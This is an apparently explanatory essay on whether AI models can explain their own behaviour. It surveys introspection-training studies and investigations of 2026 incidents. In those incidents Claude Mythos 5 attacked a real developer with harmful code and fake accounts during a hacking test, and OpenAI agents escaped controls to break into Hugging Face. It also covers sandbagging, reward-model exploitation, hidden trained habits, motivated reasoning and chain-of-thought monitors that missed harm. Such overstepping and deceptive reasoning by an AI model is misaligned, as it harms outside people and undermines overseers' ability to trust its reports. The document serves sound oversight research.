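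A broad label such as "risk-seeking" is also of limited use to someone who wants to know why a model made one particular choice.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked models for numbers. They invented 100 customers, each choosing between two products that differed in five features, and gave each customer a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per customer, without including the weights in the training data.

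One of the choices is between two central vacuum systems for Jason Bourne. The products below are from the study, but the weights and the range of each feature are invented to show the calculation:

| Feature | A | B | Weight | (A − B) ÷ range | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 20 | −0.55 | −11 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 60 | 0.15 | 9 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 70 | 0.40 | 28 |
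| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | −40 | 0.35 | −14 |
| Filtration (percent) | 97 | 95 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 |

The contributions add up to 14, so this Bourne buys A. He likes noise and dislikes a long hose. The weights are random so that nobody could guess such preferences from common sense. A model that reports a strong dislike of noise is describing ordinary shoppers, so its answer will be wrong.

After training, the researchers used 50 new choices per customer to estimate the weights each model actually used. These had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice and report the weights without stating the choice, so that the models couldn't infer the weights from their output. The reported weights had a correlation with the actual weights of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The correlations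 were 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not learned the preferences.

So far, the researchers had trained the models only on choices. They next fine-tuned them on correct reports for half the customers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This is a large improvement, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in the weights and one of 0.74 for about 55%. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

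The training also helped with 100 new customers whose preferences the researchers had not planted, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. For GPT-4o, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This matters because most behaviour that needs explaining wasn't planted either. Without random weights, though, the result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because another model could guess what Valjean wants from a cereal. The experiment did not compare the reports with such guesses.

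Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. As with Betley's models, learning the preferences may also have taught them to give matching reports. The later study of Gregor Samsa's washing machine, which used the same design, found that accurate reports and choices depended on many of the same weights. This makes it less likely that training produced the two separately, at least in that model.

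### Describing features and causal structure

A model can also learn to answer questions about its internal computation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues used existing interpretability tools to get the correct answers, then trained models to produce them in three tasks.

In the first task, the model had to describe the inputs that activate a given internal feature. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". To show the model a feature, the researchers inserted the feature's pattern of activations into the input where a word would normally go.

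In the second task, on causal structure, the researchers ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The model had to predict whether its answer would change, and to what. In the third task, the model had to predict how removing a hint would affect its answer to a multiple-choice question.

| Task | Model explained | Trained on itself | Another model trained on it | Without this training |
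|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature (score out of 100) | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Predict the effect of replacing activations (% exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint (% exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The other model was Qwen3-8B in the first row and Llama-3.1-8B in the other two. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that the answer would change for only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed.

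Training a model to describe its own features also took far less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing features, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

"Itself" is slightly loose here, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The model being explained stays fixed, and a fine-tuned copy does the explaining.

### Whether a shared format explains the advantage

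One objection is that a model may be better at describing its own activations only because it shares their format. Two networks can represent "city names" with quite different patterns of numbers. A copy of Llama can already process Llama's patterns, whereas Qwen has to learn what they stand for. Llama would then do better without needing any insight into why it produced them, much as people read their own handwriting more easily without needing to know why they wrote the words.

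Much of Li and colleagues' evidence on features fits this objection, and they suggest that similar activations predict better explanations. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the model being explained, scored 77.0, so the model had no advantage over its relative. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 when it had to learn the conversion between formats from scratch. When the researchers first trained the conversion to match the two models' activations, the 70B model's score rose to 74.1.

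On the hint task, Qwen was exactly right about itself 83.4% of the time, while Llama was exactly right about Qwen only 58.1% of the time. Familiarity with the format of supplied activations can't explain this gap, because both explainers received the same question as text and no activations from the target. Self-simulation could explain it, because a copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint and report the result. That would be a real advantage over an outsider, but it would show only what Qwen would answer without the hint, not how the hint affected its answer.

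Another approach gives the explainer the activations from the run it has to explain. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer", a new role in Qwen3.6-27B that uses the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about it in the third person. Its training included predicting the assistant's replies and identifying a hidden instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate, from a reply alone. The researchers then tested it on other behaviour, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks.

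The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, where guessing gives 0.5. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, and a more capable outside model that read the transcripts without this training scored 0.828. The training may have suited the first two outside models badly. If so, the benefit of access to the assistant's activations is closer to 0.08, the observer's lead over the third model.

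Even that smaller advantage could come from sharing a format. This would be no reason to reject the observer as a way to catch a model cheating, but it matters more if the goal is an explanation. In the tests, the observer only had to say whether a named behaviour had occurred, and the researchers did not evaluate its free-form answers. They also leave open whether the observer introspects or has just learned to model the assistant.

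### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Fine-tuning a model to explain its behaviour also shifts that behaviour somewhat, so the model may accurately describe how it used to behave rather than how it behaves now. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested for this by comparing how well a trained model's explanations fit its old and new behaviour.

Suppose Qwen3-8B originally answers A to a question with a hint and B without it. The correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer from A to B. After training on other questions, the model answers B with or without the hint, so the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would not change the answer. All the explanations in the training data described the original model, so a model that had only learned to imitate them should still describe the original behaviour.

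The researchers trained the model to reduce two quantities at once:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{error in the explanations} + \lambda \times \text{change in behaviour}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages changes in behaviour. It limited these changes but did not prevent them. On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements that depended on whether a story was in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. Guo and colleagues call this match between explanations and new behaviour *introspective coupling*. With $\lambda$ at zero, the behaviour changed much more and the explanations fitted the original model better.

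This is probably because the model learned to produce explanations by reusing the computation that produces its answers, so a change to that computation would change both. When the researchers replaced activations in the hint task, the effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with $\lambda$ at zero.

The coupling between a model's explanations and its behaviour persisted even when the training explanations came from another model. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which agreed with the correct explanations for Qwen in only 53% of cases. Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%, but its explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's. The result also bears on the shared-format objection, because the experiment compares how well one model's explanations fit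 two sets of behaviour and gives the model no activations to translate.

In another test, the researchers taught a model answers to nonsense questions containing invented words, without explanations, while training it to explain how hints affected its answers to ordinary questions. It then correctly explained the effect of hints on the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time. A model that had not learned the nonsense answers predicted these effects no better than chance. The explanations therefore matched newly learned behaviour, as we would expect if they depended on it. Betley's experiment had left open whether models' descriptions of their own habits do the same.

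But the question hardly changed, because Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue and named that cue in the question. A model that can describe what happens without the cue may still be unable to identify which of the hundred other sentences in a prompt influenced it. Guo and colleagues proposed that coupling appears only when the training explanations stay close to the model's current behaviour, but they also found some evidence against this.

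### Adapters that report what fine-tuning changed

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a planted habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single small set of added weights, the *introspection adapter*, across these versions to make each one describe its own habit when asked general questions about unusual behaviour. A further round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

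The researchers then tested the adapter on kinds of model it had not been trained on. They used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have hidden habits, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and were trained not to admit to them. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden habit. At least one guess was right 59% of the time when the agent could use the adapter, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

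Shenoy and colleagues also built nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of them disclosed at least once that they complied with harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher, so an auditor would not have learned what triggered the behaviour.

Another model had learned 52 related habits that exploited flaws in a *reward model*, a network that scores answers during training. Over 100 questions, it described 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It never disclosed their shared objective of getting high scores from the reward model. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter on versions with one habit to report, so it had little chance to learn about a common cause.

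False reports are also a problem. Two models trained to *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below their ability, produced reports of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses. Comparable models that did not sandbag produced such reports in 15.8% of theirs. One such report should therefore only about double the estimated odds that a model sandbags.

The adapter's usual task is to report how a model differs from a familiar starting model, but the starting model may already have a surprising habit. Shenoy and colleagues tested this case with two hidden habits, each time training an adapter on a model that already had the habit, but not training the adapter to report it. The models described the habits in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same habits after training the adapter. Without an adapter, the models had never acknowledged the habits when asked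 directly.

### Training on causes found in ordinary conversations

In most of these studies, researchers had planted or chosen the causes in advance. Karvonen and colleagues instead searched for surprising behaviour in ordinary use and then looked for its causes. They sampled 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator picked out unexpected behaviour and ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

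In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, so that the names no longer suggested the wrong range, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

Each investigation provided two kinds of training data. One was yes-or-no questions about particular edits, such as whether renaming the inputs would change the answer, with the measured results as the correct answers. The other was the investigator's written explanation, which could be incomplete or partly wrong.

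The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on investigations by Claude Opus, a more capable model. They also had the much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself, which is closer to the situation of a company that has no stronger model to use.

After the yes-or-no training, both models improved on new investigations, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, although their training had not targeted hints. Earlier studies had reported only narrower transfer, for instance from one format of hint to another. But on the new investigations, the trained models only matched Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same transcripts. Their AUROC scores were within 0.03 of its score.

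The models also had no advantage in predicting themselves. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same facts about Qwen, Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen did. When they trained both on facts about Llama, Qwen predicted Llama as well as Llama did. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' result on hints, which came from nearly the same pair of models. Self-simulation may explain part of the difference, since a model can work out a one-letter answer internally much more easily than it can work out how often a mistake will appear in 30 long responses. It can't explain all of the difference, because Binder's group found no advantage on hints either.

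Training on written explanations had mixed results. With planted hints, the larger Qwen's accuracy in attributing its answers to the hint rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above Opus at 0.64, but the smaller Qwen did not improve. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models' predictions worse, because the trained models had learned what a good investigation report looks like but made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

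### What would show that training reaches unanticipated behaviour

Imagine that the makers of the doorway robot train it to explain stops, using several hundred whose causes they have measured. A month later it starts reversing out of the lift, which no robot in the training data did. Before investigating, they ask for an explanation from both the robot and an outside model with the same logs and training. The robot's answer is the reflection in the handrail, while the outside model's is the closing doors. When they cover the handrail, the robot stops reversing.

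One such success could be luck, so the engineers would need to repeat this with many new kinds of behaviour, write down every answer before investigating, and count the wrong ones. They would also need to ask an open question, because a question like "Was it the handrail?" already includes the answer.

None of these studies has shown a model reporting a behaviour that researchers had not already identified. The observer's tests included false claims to have run code, which arose without anyone planting them, but the question named the behaviour. The reward-model exploiter described 16 habits, including one it had not been trained on directly. That is a small step beyond the training data, but the habit was already on the researchers' list.

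Karvonen and colleagues came closest to a full test, because they asked trained models for open explanations of behaviour that had surprised an investigator. They had done much of the work a full test would need, and a complete investigation cost only one or two dollars. But the explanations were wrong too often to help a strong reader. The researchers also scored the explanations by how well they predicted the results of experiments the investigator had already thought of, so an explanation that correctly named a cause the investigator had missed might have earned no credit.

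## Investigations of AI agents that overstepped their instructions

The training studies examined behaviour that researchers had planted or looked for. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to explain behaviour it had not expected. AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. After the permitted methods failed, the model submitted harmful code to the software project of a real developer unconnected to the test, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The developer refused, and according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

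Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. During the testing, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off.

The model had also left a reason for targeting these people, whom it called "personas" and described as simulated characters in the exercise. If that was why it attacked them, the cause was a factual mistake that better information would have prevented. AISI wrote in its first report on the incident, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

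### Restarting the agent from edited notes

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested the stated reason by changing what the model knew. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the software periodically has the agent summarise its work and continue from the summary alone. The AISI researchers generated such a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful code, edited it, and restarted the agent from it. A separate program simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing the agent did reached the internet.

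They first removed misleading words from the summary, such as by changing "personas" to "people". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that an account was long-standing and predated the exercise, that the apparent link to the exercise was a coincidence of names, and that the attack would affect real people.

The researchers ran two kinds of continuation from each edited summary. In the first, the agent continued its task for up to 50 turns, and another language model judged whether it had continued the attack, counting preparations as well as attempts. In the second, the researchers asked the agent directly about the developer and about what the exercise allowed. They ran the first kind 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

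This is a counterfactual test of the model's own explanation. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the developer was a simulated character, evidence that the developer was real should both change its answers and stop the attack.

The clarifications changed only Mythos 5's answers. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. (If the true rate were below about 89%, the chance of seeing 25 out of 25 would be less than 5%.) So the reason it gave does not explain why it continued.

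The researchers also added a section to the summary stating that the developers were real and telling the agent not to attack them. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find concerning. But the direct order nearly always changed what the agent did, although facts about the developer had made no visible difference. The other 22 runs are more useful for interpreting the experiment because they show that the agent could change course in response to its notes, so the 16 clarifications did not fail simply because it ignored what it had read.

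The edited summary still listed further steps of the attack under "next steps", which may partly explain why the agent continued. An agent that mostly works through its to-do list would have done so regardless of what it had concluded about the developer. This would be less sinister, but it would cast just as much doubt on the model's own explanation.

### Answers and actions from separate runs

The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) wrongly reports that, after agreeing the attack would be harmful, the model "subsequently proceeded with the attack". The model's answers about harm and its attacks came from separate continuations of the same notes, and the runs that attacked had not just been asked whether attacking was harmful.

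The answers show that the notes contained enough information for Mythos 5 to reach the right conclusion when a question prompted it to, but not that it had reached that conclusion while it was attacking. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many of the others, the agent may never have considered such harm.

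The gap also appeared in other models, though its size depended on the question. In conditions where they frequently attacked, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Of the seven models in this comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. Because two reasonable wordings give different results, neither answer can safely be treated as what a model "really believed".

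In a further experiment on the order of events, the researchers took the 25 attacking runs with all 16 clarifications and, after every turn, asked Mythos 5 about the developer in a separate branch. The longer the attack had gone on, the more often the model answered that the developer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task.

New information might have justified this change, so the researchers had Claude Opus 5 assess what the agent had found. It judged that the findings counted against any link between the developer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, counted neither way in six, and favoured a link in one. The stated belief therefore became more common even though the evidence mostly went against it. We would expect this if the agent was fitting its statement to what it had already done, as the split-brain patient did when he explained the shovel.

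### Bad arguments for one conclusion

When the researchers asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 usually gave reasons for its answer. The researchers listed 15 kinds of reason that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared. In the most common, which appeared in about 90% of answers, the model inferred that an AI agent ran the project because its files included instructions for an AI coding assistant. But many human programmers also use these assistants and keep such files.

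Some of the other arguments were worse. In 21% of answers, the model cited the project's resemblance to the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 17%, it argued that the developer couldn't be an outsider because a responsible exercise would never authorise an attack on one. This assumes that the exercise had authorised the attack. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world around it was artificial.

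What makes an argument of this kind invalid is easiest to see from Bayes' rule, written for a piece of evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(\text{simulated}\mid E)}{P(\text{real}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{simulated})}{P(E\mid \text{real})} \times \frac{P(\text{simulated})}{P(\text{real})}$$

If real and simulated programmers are equally likely to keep an assistant's instruction file, the first fraction on the right is 1 and seeing the file doesn't change the odds. Someone who initially thought the developer was nine times as likely to be simulated as real should hold the same view after seeing the file, and shouldn't cite the file as a reason for it.

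All the invalid arguments the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model tested, including less capable models from Anthropic, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning that reaches a conclusion partly because the conclusion would let the model finish its task acceptably. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* had already applied the term to AI agents' write-ups of their own work, which could persuade other AI systems working on the same project.

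The bad arguments all pointed one way, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears. The developer was real, so a model that concluded this had good arguments available and little need for bad ones. Targets in hacking exercises are also normally simulated, and a model that had learned this from many exercises would tend to mistake real targets for simulated ones even if nothing in the task pushed it toward that conclusion.

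An expectation that was there from the start does not easily explain why the agent's answers drifted during the attack. For a more direct test, researchers could reverse the incentive by letting the agent continue a task only if its target is real, and then see whether its bad arguments favour that conclusion.

### Where the two organisations' replays agree

Anthropic investigated the same incident separately, also by restarting the model from points in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays from one point before it, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

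Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic edited Mythos 5's internal notes in replays of the incident to warn that its actions could harm real people. When the warning came before the attack began, the share of replays in which the model launched it fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model abandoned it on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

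The fall from 83% to 13% is consistent with AISI's finding that 16 clarifications changed nothing, because AISI restarted the agent after it had created an account and posted to the developer's project. Those runs are comparable to Anthropic's later replays, and the two sets of results agree closely. A thought about real people could stop Mythos 5 before it committed to a course of action, but had almost no effect afterwards.

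Anthropic calls this "momentum". According to Infobae's summary of the explanation, after several steps of a strategy, the model became convinced by its own progress notes that the approach was already sound. This is also consistent with AISI's restarts, where the summaries were made of such notes. One could test whether the notes cause the momentum by, for example, restarting the agent with the same history but a summary that someone else has written from scratch. AISI's edits came close to this test but left the plan in place.

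So the answer to "Why did it attack?" depends on whether the question is about the model's behaviour before or during the attack. Beforehand, its failure to consider that real people were involved seems to have been an important part of the cause. During the attack, whether real people were involved mostly didn't affect what the model did, though it kept making statements about it. Infobae reports that Mythos 5 maintained in its reasoning that the project's maintainers were part of the simulation, while describing other users in the same conversation as real people.

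### A company that took its model's word

Anthropic had already learned to be careful with such statements. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises, and in August it found a fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation, and it treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models.

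In September Anthropic withdrew that account, which it had based on the models' chains of thought, and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". One reason was the result of resampling an incident in which Mythos 5 had published a harmful software package. Edits that made it clearer that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

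Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the agent had received, without the history of the task. The copies were much more likely than the agent to read the results as signs of a real system. The agent thus did worse than an observer with the same abilities and less information, which is close to the reverse of privileged access. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Analyses of its activations suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, but Anthropic calls that evidence weak.

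Claude Opus 4.7's stated reason held up better than Mythos 5's. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was in scope, because it could reach the company's systems from the exercise and the name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often, which is consistent with its explanation. Mythos 5's explanation failed this kind of test. Both explanations would have looked equally sincere to someone who had only the transcripts.

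The remaining case shows that a single transcript can mislead even when its ending seems clear. An internal research model decided that it had reached a replica of the whole internet, later realised that this was wrong, and immediately stopped its attack. In most of the replays from that transcript, the model continued attacking. Anthropic concludes that the original ending may have been luck, although the model appeared to stop because it had found out the truth.

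None of this establishes where the behaviour came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they lack information about the training. Anthropic, which has that information, found examples of biased reasoning in training transcripts, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of this suggestion. Anthropic found no single root cause.

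### Whether newer models improved or recognised the test

To see how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises in which an agent had run out of permitted options and could turn to an attack on outsiders. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver harmful code, and what its reasoning gave as the main reason when it held back:

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given for holding back |
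|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column shows how a self-explanation can add information that the behaviour alone does not provide. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of zero, but if their stated reasons are right, GPT-5.5 would attack more often in exercises where attacking was easier and Opus 5.5 would not. Järviniemi and colleagues make the first of these predictions for all three models that cited obstacles. Nobody has yet reported testing this by making the exercises easier.

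Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised they were being tested and behaved accordingly.

AISI bases its doubt on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its chains of thought, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often. The gap between 2% and 45% also shows that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is poor evidence that the model couldn't recognise one, so comparing only the runs with no such mention would not settle the dispute.

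Anthropic reported in September that adding certain training exercises reduced biased reasoning in an evaluation it had held back from training. Because Anthropic changed the supposed cause directly, this is better evidence than a comparison between successive models that differ in many ways. But the improvement was again measured by an evaluation, and a model might have learned to recognise evaluations from the same exercises. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In Anthropic's own simulated version of a flawed exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%, a much smaller difference than AISI found.

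By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true because AISI's exercises were simulated. Attacking people it correctly believes are fictional reveals less about how the model would treat real people, so AISI left Astra out of its main analysis of the July incident.

Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to count such attacks as important evidence. Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real. The researchers cite an OpenAI figure that 0.76% of its internal traffic from actual use contained similar statements. Because these statements appear in both simulations and real use, an investigator can't use them to determine whether the model would have acted differently in the other setting.

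### Inferring a motive from messages

In another incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk (2026) investigated as outsiders, on behalf of Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior…* examines how the agents acted, reasoned and worked together.

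When agents work together, investigators may also have the messages the agents sent one another. These are somewhat different evidence from an agent's answers to an investigator. An agent that asks others for help has to describe what it is trying to do well enough for them to act on it, and investigators can check whether the others did so. The agent is also not writing to justify itself to someone asking about a break-in.

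However, agents that have all read the same messages do not provide independent evidence. One early message with a persuasive account of the goal could shape all the later ones, including those from agents that joined in for another reason.

Investigators can test a motive inferred from agents' messages by rerunning the task with that motive removed. For example, if the messages suggest that the agents broke into a computer to get a password, investigators can give them the password at the start. If that was their motive, the agents should now have little reason to break in. If they still do, the messages did not fully explain the break-in.

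### What investigators can do with an agent's own words

Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the models' chains of thought and answers to questions. They list this as a limitation, noting that both come from the systems under investigation and that it is unclear how to verify them. They add that they could not have understood the incident at all without the chains of thought.

These statements are compatible because the words were used differently at different stages. The researchers drew their hypothesis from the talk of "personas", and several of the 16 clarifications removed or corrected facts that Mythos 5 had cited in its answers. But the finding that the hypothesis failed is based on what the agent did in the replays, so it would hold even if every sentence in the transcripts were unreliable, apart from some uncertainty about how the judging model classified the runs.

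The claim of motivated reasoning depends much more heavily on the model's words. The counts of invalid arguments measure only how Mythos 5 defends a conclusion when asked. AISI's preliminary look at its chains of thought found similar patterns, which makes the claim more plausible. But a model could write down bad arguments that had no influence on its actions, just as models in the hint experiments left out influences that did. The frequency of thoughts about harm and the whole dispute over recognising tests have the same weakness.

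Monitors that take a model's stated reasoning at face value can miss harmful behaviour. Anthropic tested automatic monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event and look for sabotage or reckless behaviour. They would have missed Mythos 5's harmful software package, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. Jacovi and Goldberg feared that a false but plausible explanation would have the same effect on a judge. Another set of monitors, which block actions while the agent is working, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

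Investigators also need to know which model wrote the text they are reading. Developers often supply only a summary of the chain of thought, written by another model. When AISI replayed the incident with such summaries, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. The researchers believe that the summarising model produced these refusals in response to the material it was given. A similar refusal appeared in the record of the original incident, where a reader could easily have taken it for hesitation by Mythos 5.

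AISI could examine this because it had the complete reasoning of every model in the study, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine the transcripts of Anthropic's own incidents. Most people who investigate an agent's misbehaviour will have less information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought. An investigator working from such a report has neither the agent's stated reason nor the notes needed to restart the agent.
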